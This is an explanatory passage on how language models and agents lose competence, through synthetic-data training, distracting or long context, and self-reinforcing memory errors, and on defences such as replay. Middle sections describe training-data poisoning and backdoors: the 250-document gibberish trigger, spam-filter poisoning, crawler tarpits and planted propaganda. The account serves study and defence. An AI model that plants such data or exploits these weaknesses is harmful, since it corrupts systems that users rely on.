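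The share of synthetic data matters for language models too. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), which examines recursive training in models that write programs, cites an earlier experiment with logical expressions, whose correctness a computer can check. In that experiment, the share of synthetic data was the main predictor of collapse.

Researchers still have to separate the damage carried by generated text from the damage carried by a model's weights. *SIGMA* (2026) describes an experiment that could do this, using 1,000 short texts and a fixed proportion of real data. In one version, every generation starts from the same base model, so only the generated text can carry errors forward. In the other, each generation also starts from the previous generation's weights. If models deteriorate only in the second version, returning to the base model before each round of training should prevent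 the damage, even if the model is still trained on its own text.

When a language model updates its weights while answering, resetting it after each task leaves errors little time to build up. Models that carry their updates forward can accumulate errors much as a classifier does on a long stream of images. ETA looked stable over 750,000 images but collapsed over 7.5 million, which suggests testing these models for at least as long as they will run between resets.

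## Can unfamiliar material in the prompt or in memory do it without any training?

A language model can fail at its core task without any change to its weights, because everything in its context can influence each word it writes. If a question follows fifty pages of unrelated notes, the model may answer with a number from the notes or fail to follow an instruction on the first page, but it answers as well as before once the notes are removed.

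Part of this competition happens in the model's attention. Before producing a token, the model gives each earlier token i a relevance score sᵢ and turns the scores into shares:

share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The attention shares always add up to 1, so extra tokens take some away from those that matter. Suppose one token holds the fact the model needs and scores 5 points higher than every other token. Among 100 other tokens it gets about 60% of the attention, but among 10,000 it gets only 1.5%. Real models make many such calculations in parallel and can learn to score the right token much higher, so a long context doesn't have to cause failure. Irrelevant text that resembles relevant text is harder to handle, because it can score highly too.

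An accurate sentence in plain English can mislead a model simply because it is irrelevant to the question, so text that misleads a model may be neither unfamiliar nor low-quality.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school mathematics problems. In one problem, Maria uses a bar of soap every two months and each bar costs $8, so the correct answer for her yearly spending is $48. When the researchers added that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months, the model used the 10 in one of its calculations and answered $960.

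With step-by-step reasoning, the early OpenAI model code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. It solved every version of only six of the 100 problems, although this is a strict standard, since each problem had about 40 versions. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%).

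Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

Two years later, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still found that irrelevant material affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractions made models more robust. Neither experiment included the leading models of late 2026, so the 2023 figures are mainly of historical interest.

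### Longer inputs

Irrelevant text also makes the input longer, and length alone can do harm. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. When the filler extended general-knowledge problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 24.2%. The model could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, so it often failed to use facts it could find.

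Du and colleagues then blocked the models' attention to the filler, so that they could attend only to the facts and the question. Scores still fell when the hidden gap was 30,000 tokens long:

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, hidden gap | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral 7B, hidden gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
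| General knowledge | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Diluted attention can't explain these losses, because the filler received no attention. The only remaining difference was the distance between the facts and the question. Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models biased towards certain positions, which would make a very long input unfamiliar whatever it contains. The gap left by hiding the filler may itself be unfamiliar, since Llama lost 50 points on programming with the gap but only 19.4 when the filler was blank space. Distance can't be the whole explanation either, because Llama still lost up to 20 points when the blank space came before both the facts and the question, keeping them together.

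Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly, but it lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on general knowledge. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found a weakness in commercial models too, using more realistic tests. Researchers asked models about past conversations and gave them either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, and the difference remained when the models were allowed to reason first. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said that the history didn't contain a date when it did. Chroma makes a database for finding relevant text, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but it also published its code.

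In another test, Chroma hid a fact in a long text. All 18 models found it more easily when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma has no explanation for this, but the scrambled text was surely less familiar to the models, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main problem in a long context.

Some newer models handle long histories better, at least on some tasks. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports that scores generally fell as conversation histories grew from a week to three months, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept or improved their scores on recommendations. Reasoning scores fell most, from 18 to 1 for one memory system. The longer histories also contained more facts that had since changed, so length was not the only difference.

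A simple remedy is to trim the input. Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem with only those facts in the context. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of filler, this method raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a test that required finding answers in several documents. The model can't recover facts it fails to copy, so the method depends on copying the right ones.

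### Long conversations

A model can perform worse in a conversation even if everything the user says is relevant. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal no more than one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1's score on writing database queries, for example, fell from 93.0% to 46.0%.

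The models tended to guess an answer before they had all the requirements and then rely too heavily on that guess, so the misleading material in the context was largely text they had written themselves. Models trained to reason at length did no better. Performance on translation didn't drop, probably because each new piece added sentences to translate without changing the earlier ones.

The models kept most of their ability. Their best attempts were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to models misunderstanding what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. This explanation is compatible with Laban and Hayashi's results, and the user gets a worse answer whether or not it is right.

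Laban and Hayashi also compared ways to help the model recover, on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

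Repeating every piece of the task at the end of the conversation recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. Putting the same pieces in a single message, as a user could do in a new conversation, raised the score by another 14.3 points. The earlier conversation evidently kept hurting performance even after the model had a complete restatement of the task. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise that when a model loses track of the task, users ask it to gather all their requirements into one message, then paste that message into a new conversation.

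Real conversations differ from these simulations, and all 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Research on the problem continued in 2026, when *Found in Conversation* used the same kind of test for a method that trains models to handle such conversations better.

### How one bad record spreads

Starting a new conversation doesn't help if the misleading text is in stored memory. Many agents save a record of each finished task and retrieve similar records when a new task arrives. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps if the stored output is correct, but if it is wrong, the agent may copy the mistake and save it in a second record, which can mislead it again.

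Suppose an agent reads one randomly chosen record before each task. It makes a mistake with probability e if the record is correct and c if the record is faulty. If it stores everything, the share of tasks it gets wrong eventually settles at the value q for which

q = qc + (1 − q)e, so q = e/(1 − c + e)

With e = 10% and c = 80%, the agent eventually fails 33% of its tasks. If a checker rejects every faulty record, the failure rate stays at 10%. If the checker catches only half of them, the rate rises to about 16%.

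Xiong and colleagues tested checking on three agents, all mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with a small set of records, and these were their success rates:

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
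| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every new record was worse than storing none, though only very slightly on network attacks. The strict check worked best for all three agents, but it needs a correct answer or a reliable human reviewer. The language model's approval was much less dependable, and in the driving task the agent did worse with it than with no new records.

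The quality of the checker also determined whether deleting records helped. Xiong and colleagues tested deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results. With strict checking, this raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the language model as the judge, the same deletion method lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because it removed useful records. Checking records only when they enter memory may not be enough. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of robot agents, describes a system that checks each entry once, and the system's developers warn that entries may later become outdated or misleading.

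### When agents rewrite what they have learned

Agents often condense records into general rules, because a short rule is easier to reuse than a long history. But a rule can leave out a condition that mattered. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such an error could survive even if someone deletes the rule. The agent follows the faulty rule in several tasks, saves what it did, and later derives the same rule from those records.

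They compared several kinds of memory in three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents succeeded about 41% of the time with no memory of earlier tasks, 49.0% with stored rules, and 53.5% with the original records stored. Memory therefore helped overall, as it did for the agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested. But ExpeL, an existing method that stores lessons from experience, lowered Llama 4 Scout's success on household tasks from 29.3% without memory to 7.2%.

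The best design, at 59.9%, kept the original records, wrote fresh guidance for a task when it seemed useful, and then discarded it. When Wang and colleagues stored the guidance instead, Llama's success on household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7%. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next lost only 3.3 points on the same tasks. The comparison is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm. The evidence that errors lead to more errors through new records is weaker, because it consists of correlations between earlier and later rules.

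Repeated rewriting can also damage sound advice. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that became worse at the problems its memory came from. Forbidding it to rewrite existing entries raised its score by 6.8. Also hiding those entries while it wrote new ones raised the score by 26.8. Keeping the original records worked even better.

Current models have this weakness too. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, expert-written instructions for particular kinds of task, which agent developers call skills. Each model tried to improve the skills by rewriting them 30 times, without seeing how well they worked. The average success rate on SkillsBench, a set of practical computer tasks, fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by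 14.6 after 30, with every model losing at least 10.

To see what had disappeared, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills of its own on the same topics, without seeing the experts' versions. After 30 rewrites, the models had kept 84.2% of the experts' points that appeared in all ten of their own versions, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models had mostly removed material that was unfamiliar to them. As in recursive degradation, unusual material disappeared first, but here the cause was the models' own biases more than chance.

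Restoring the lost guidance that the models would not have written themselves recovered most of the lost performance on SkillsBench. Leaving the original text unchanged worked better. When Guo and colleagues marked that guidance in the original and told the agent to follow it, the agent's success rate rose 4.8 points above its rate with the unmarked text.

Summarising the context is a riskier remedy than trimming it. Both shorten it, but a summary may drop or change an unusual detail that an exact copy of the relevant passage would keep.

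### When the library grows

Even a library of sound entries can harm an agent's performance if the agent reads too many of them. In *EconSkills* (2026), web agents answered questions about economic data using none, some or all of a library of 50 skills. Their success rate was 28.1% with no skills, 28.3% with the five that seemed most relevant, 24.4% with five chosen at random, and 11.4% with all 50. Compared with using no skills, the drop with five random ones could be due to chance, but the drop with all 50 was far too large for that.

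Retrieving the five most relevant skills prevented the loss but brought almost no overall gain, because it helped on tasks from the same families as the skills and hurt performance on the others. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a robot system in which retrieval mattered more. The system's success rate was 93% with relevant entries and 66% with random ones.

Finding the right entry also becomes harder as a library grows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which accuracy in choosing the right skill was 96–98% with libraries of 16 to 32 skills but 64% with 256. In *SkillZip* (2026), the accuracy of one search method's first choice fell from 72.1% with 200 skills to 41.8% with 100,000, mainly because it picked similar but wrong skills more often. Grouping skills into a hierarchy can delay the decline.

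*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that an agent that picks the wrong skill can still benefit if the skill is related to the task, and that picking the right one doesn't guarantee success. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the decline in scores came as the library grew from one skill to 10, especially in weaker models, and scores changed little between 10 and 30. The usual failure was to use no skill at all.

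Better search would not prevent every failure. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory setups and found that when one failed, the evidence it needed was available ten times as often as it was missing. Llama also had trouble using available information when it could recite a problem but not solve it.

More capable models seem to manage their skill libraries better. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex built a fairly small library and reused its skills often, while the much older GPT-4o collected many narrow skills it rarely reused. Tests of memory usually measure how much it helps, so harm can go unnoticed. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) offers a way to measure that harm by adding known proportions of outdated and contradictory records to an agent's memory.

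### Undoing the damage

Starting a new conversation clears misleading text from the context but not from stored memory, so a faulty record can do harm whenever the agent retrieves it. Engineers can at least read and delete such a record, which they can't do with a mistake in the weights.

Deleting one faulty record may not be enough, because the agent may already have copied the mistake into others. Restoring a copy of the memory saved before the first faulty record removes all of them, but also removes every good record added since. A more selective method is to log which stored rules the agent reads during each task, as Wang and colleagues did for their analysis, and then check the records written after it read a faulty one. The log doesn't show whether a rule changed what the agent did, so someone still has to judge which of those records are sound.

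## Can someone cause the loss on purpose?

The losses described so far were accidents, but someone can also try to cause one by feeding a learning system data meant to make it useless at its core task. Security researchers call this an availability attack, because users can no longer rely on the system to do its job. An integrity attack instead plants a particular wrong behaviour, such as recommending one company's cars, and leaves the rest of the system working. According to the OECD, the US standards agency NIST (2025) includes both categories, and a third for privacy, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

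### A spam filter that blocked real mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. When they added 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, the retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that this would make the filter useless to most users.

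The attack messages were full of words that also appear in ordinary mail. SpamBayes gives each word a score, which is roughly

score = s/(s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages containing the word and h is the share of legitimate messages containing it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a client's surname appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If all 101 attack messages contain the surname, s rises to about 2% while h stays at 0.2%, so the score jumps to 0.91. The real filter also adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen.

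The training labels were all correct, since the attack messages really were spam. But the 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. At 1%, the attacker would therefore have supplied about three quarters of all the words.

An availability attack can also target a single message. For example, a company might try to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of attack by adding 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. Guessing only 30% of a target's words correctly was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, though this figure is rough because they tested only 20.

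### What happened to Tay

The best-known case of users spoiling a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was soon posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust (Ingram, Fortune, 2016). Microsoft took it offline in under 16 hours (Ethics Unwrapped, *IA y confianza*, 2025), and the company's head of research had apologised by 25 March (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016).

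It is less clear how much of this Tay learned. Microsoft called Tay a machine learning project and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". *TayTweets with Trolls*, from Harvard's D3 Institute, adds that Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model. But Tay also had a "repeat after me" feature, which let users make it post offensive messages without teaching it anything. None of these accounts explains the learning method, shows whether users' messages changed the model's weights, or compares Tay's answers to the same questions before and after the abuse.

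Users made the chatbot Tay unfit for service within a day, but the evidence doesn't establish that they did so by poisoning its training data, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) says. They may have done it largely through messages that Tay read and repeated, in which case starting a new conversation would have been enough to restore it.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes the largest experiment so far on planting data in pretraining. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, to teach the model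 to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Security researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to make text noticeably worse.

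For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed that percentage, they would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length in this model's training data, compared with about 7,000 for the smallest model, so the growth of training sets would by itself protect large models. That protection disappears if attackers need only a fixed number of documents, and a larger training set may even help them, because it draws on more places where they can plant text.

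Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger. In the network with two weights, new training disturbed an old answer only when the inputs overlapped. Clean text without the trigger should likewise have little effect on what the model learned about the trigger.

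The attack makes a model useless only when the trigger appears. To check for wider damage, Souly and colleagues tested a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks all stayed within 0.01 of the original model's. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can cause a general loss of competence. Large models can tolerate a lot of accidental junk when it is mixed with enough good text, and there is no evidence here that a few hundred deliberately bad pages would do more general harm.

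A common trigger, such as the name of a programming language, would affect many more users than a rare one. But ordinary training text contains plenty of sensible sentences about that language, and these would counteract the planted gibberish. Souly and colleagues used triggers that people would almost never type, so 250 documents may not be enough for a common one.

### Junk for AI crawlers

Some website owners now deliberately serve junk to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. Many use a tarpit, which traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Two well-known tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine, appeared in January 2025. Iocaine's developer told Ars Technica (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*) that crawlers were taking up nearly all of his server's bandwidth. According to its documentation, Iocaine is meant to reduce that load.

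Larger companies have adopted the idea too. The internet services company Cloudflare launched a similar maze, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025, according to *LLM Honeypotting* (Tamasevicius, 2026). Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* reports that the Associated Press and Condé Nast have started using it. But in July 2026, Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* reported that only a small group of publishers and online shops were testing decoy content, mainly to make scraping more expensive.

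Activists launched Poison Fountain around the start of 2026 to target the models themselves. The service supplies websites with text and computer code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. Futurism reported that the activists are said to work for major US AI companies. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 322 samples of the service's output by hand and found a factual or logical defect in 68% of them.

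They also looked for such material in the Common Crawl archive. In the first half of 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three sites that served junk, but only 14 of them came from Poison Fountain. It stored another 4,353 from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a training set that developers can download, and found one page from Nepenthes.

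The result from Souly and colleagues doesn't carry over, even though 564 is more than 250, because their planted documents all repeated one association between a trigger and gibberish, while the pages from these sites have no trigger in common. Zhang and colleagues trained no model on the junk, and no one is known to have measured a deployed model getting worse because of it. Rambler notes that OpenAI has acknowledged attempts to poison what its crawlers collect, but that doesn't show the attempts had any effect.

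False claims planted on the web have had visible effects. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* recounts how a writer published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Models are not usually retrained that quickly, so the chatbots probably found the page through a web search instead of learning the claim in training. DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes an audit of Common Crawl that found propaganda from a network called Pravda, along with signs that language models had absorbed some of it. Both cases involve particular false claims, and a chatbot that repeats one may be just as competent at other tasks as before.

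### What stands in the attacker's way

A planted document has to reach the training set before it can do anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted as comments on other people's websites. They simulated the posting on archived pages, to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the quality filters. The chance of getting through every stage is

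0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training set. The true number may be higher, because the estimate leaves out many sites' defences against automated posting.

Removing duplicates made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. It works better against methods that repeat pages. One blogger's home-made tarpit served the same few pages under many addresses, and its 179 captures in Common Crawl contained 55 different documents.

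Planted text can affect a model even when it makes up a tiny share of the training data. Graf and colleagues trained models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, then measured how much more often these models preferred that company than clean models did. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the shift was 19.0 percentage points when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, and still 11.2 points when it made up 0.001%.

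Later fine-tuning on ordinary data with no planted text removed more of the bias, reducing the 19.0-point shift to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the shift fell only from 18.6 points to 7.4. If this trend continues, fine-tuning would remove even more of the bias from models of commercial size, but nobody has tested that here.

The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive further training. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching trigger, and they report that their pretraining attacks did not survive fine-tuning. But they cite earlier work in which a gibberish trigger survived fine-tuning.

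### How well do defences work?

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures the effect of each message before the filter learns from it. They trained small filters with and without the message and compared their accuracy on 50 other messages. Every message from the broad attack reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between those values perfectly separated attack messages from ordinary spam, although they tried it on only 120 ordinary spam messages.

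The same defence failed against the narrow attack because the damage appeared only on a future message that was not in the test. The defence would miss a backdoor for the same reason, unless the test happened to include its trigger. Retraining a large language model to judge each document would also take far too much compute.

Developers of language models rely more on filters, and some have another model rephrase web pages before training. The results below come from Nelson and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues:

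| Defence | Planted material | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring each message's effect | Spam aimed at all legitimate mail | 100% |
| Three public filters for web text | Pages from Nepenthes and Iocaine | 93.3–100% |
| The same three filters | Text from Poison Fountain | 49.2–99.9% |
| A public filter for code | Code from Poison Fountain | 6.4% |
| Rephrasing by a language model | Gibberish after a trigger | 98.8% |
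| Rephrasing by a language model | Claims that one company is better | 34.7% |

Rephrasing works well against gibberish because a model asked to write clear English won't reproduce random characters. A fluent false claim is much more likely to remain after rephrasing, so this defence works better against a crude availability attack than against propaganda.

The web text filters also discard most genuine pages, so their high figures don't mean that they recognised the junk. Two of the three kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary crawled pages, partly because most crawled pages were not in English. The code filter removed 5.0% of real code, almost the same as for the poisoned code. It checks whether code looks normal, not whether it works. However, someone would have to upload the poisoned code to public repositories before it could reach a training set of this kind.

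Zhang and colleagues recommend checking that the functions a program calls exist and that the program behaves as it should. They also suggest using activists' posts to identify sites that serve junk. Language models are not yet a dependable substitute for human checkers in finding the errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the human checkers in their study scored 0.92 with one another, while six language models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts.

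## How can the loss be prevented or reversed?

### Making the model harder to disturb

A developer who expects to keep updating a model can start protecting it during pretraining. A small change to a well-trained model does more damage the more sharply the loss on the old data curves in the direction of that change. A smaller update does less damage but may also teach the model less. A model that starts from a flatter region can change as much as the new task requires while losing less of what it learned before.

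Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for flatter regions with a method called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights w. SAM lowers the worst loss within a short distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

At each step, the training program moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the training loss, calculates the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights.

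Researchers pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters, either in the ordinary way or with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. SAM reduced forgetting most in a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code. Fine-tuning raised this model's loss on pretraining text by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but by only 0.1 after SAM, an 80% reduction. SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining because models pretrained in the ordinary way became more fragile as they saw more text.

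SAM needs two gradient calculations per step, which roughly doubles the computation required for training. Using it only for the last 10% of pretraining adds about 10% and keeps much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, by training it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the usual method. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% on another and 35% on general instructions. It did not help after fine-tuning on texts about music, and they have no explanation for this exception. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model had a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 compared with 43.2.

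Developers can also mix some of the material they will need later into pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained copies of a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text. For some copies, they mixed in part or all of a music dataset, which made up at most about 3% of the text. They then trained every copy on music until it stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on chemistry.

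All the copies were about equally good at music just after the music stage, but after the chemistry stage, those that had seen more music during pretraining remembered more of it. A test at release would therefore have missed the difference. In another experiment, each copy saw every music text exactly once, either during pretraining or afterwards. Moving more texts into pretraining made the model worse at music at first but better after chemistry, so the timing itself mattered.

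The benefit also appeared in models with 1 billion parameters. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, likewise reports that a few percent of relevant data in pretraining is enough to build resistance to forgetting. Early mixing takes little extra computing, but the developer has to know in advance which skills will need protection. It can't help a company that starts from another developer's finished model.

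### Choosing the new data

Filtering new data for quality keeps out junk and saves computation. Öncel and colleagues compared training on 6 billion tokens of web text that had passed a strict filter with training on 40 billion that had passed a looser one. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B did equally well on news questions with either set. OLMo 2 1B did slightly better with the larger set, scoring 0.51 rather than 0.49. Most of the improvement came in the first third of training, so short runs may be enough.

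A quality filter doesn't show whether the model has anything to learn from a text. A simple novelty check measures how badly the model predicts it, but random characters also score highly on that measure. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, solve this by subtracting the loss of a second model:

score = current model's loss − reference model's loss

For new texts, the reference is a specialist, a copy of the model that they first train on the new data alone. For old texts, it is the model as it was before the update. A high score on a new text means that there is something left to learn, while a high score on an old text means that the model has begun to forget it. Here is an invented example for a model that is learning law:

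| Text | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New court ruling on an unfamiliar subject | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Old article the model has begun to forget | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| New ruling much like ones the model knows | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Old article the model still predicts well | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Random characters in the new data | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

If the next training batch has room for two texts, the method picks the unfamiliar ruling and the half-forgotten article. It leaves out the random characters unless the specialist has memorised them. It would not filter out a fluent false claim, because a specialist can learn one as easily as a true claim.

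### How much replay is enough?

Choosing old texts this way is a form of replay, the most direct remedy for forgetting. But each old text either replaces a new one or makes training more expensive, so developers want to use as few as they can.

For short fine-tuning runs, 1% may be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, using up to 30 million new tokens and between 0% and 5% replay. They found that the rise in loss on pretraining text follows

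rise = A × D^β / [(1 + Bp) × N]^α + E

where D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of parameters, p is the share of replay, and the other letters are constants that they fitted separately for each kind of text. The formula treats replay as if it made the model larger. For scientific papers, B is 544, so 1% replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 6.4 times larger. With α = 0.74, that reduces the first term by 75%. The reduction is about 96% for mathematics problems, which are very unlike web text, but only about half for Wikipedia articles. The constant E, about 0.05 or 0.06, remains however much replay the developer uses.

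Replay at the 1% level hardly affected how well the models learned the new material, and sometimes improved learning when there was little new material. But the formula also predicts that forgetting grows with the amount of new data, so 1% is a starting point for a small dataset and may be too little for a larger one.

Thede and colleagues found that 10% replay did not stop forgetting during continued pretraining on legal text, which is a longer kind of update. A 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model's performance on general tasks still fell by 6.7 points. Replay on Demand reduced this drop to 4.9 points and cut the rise in loss on general text from 0.125 to 0.071, while the model learned the legal text equally well. When the same model learned German, the method used 24% replay, concentrated on the subjects the model was forgetting fastest.

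The method saves a developer from trying many replay shares, but the developer must train the specialist first and have the current model score twice as many texts as it trains on.

### Replay without the original data

Companies that start from someone else's model often can't get its training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a substitute in which the model writes its own replay text before the update. When the researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker for the start of a text, it wrote research abstracts, stories and programs much like those in ordinary pretraining data.

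They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with the training loss

total loss = loss on new data + λ × KL(original model ‖ updated model)

The KL divergence is an average over the replay text, and λ sets its weight. This is a form of self-distillation because a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. The method almost completely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge.

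The penalty worked equally well with text borrowed from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. But when the researchers trained Llama to predict the borrowed text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that ordinary training made Llama learn the borrowed text as another new dataset, while the penalty only required its predictions to stay the same. Borrowed text doesn't always increase forgetting. Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data as replay for Qwen models, and their method reduced losses on general tasks by 43% to 60% compared with no replay.

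No kind of replay can add capacity to a model that has none left. One tiny model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, about 17,000 for each of its 6 million parameters. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty. A similar model with much less pretraining improved its Spanish without getting worse at English.

### Choosing a learning rate

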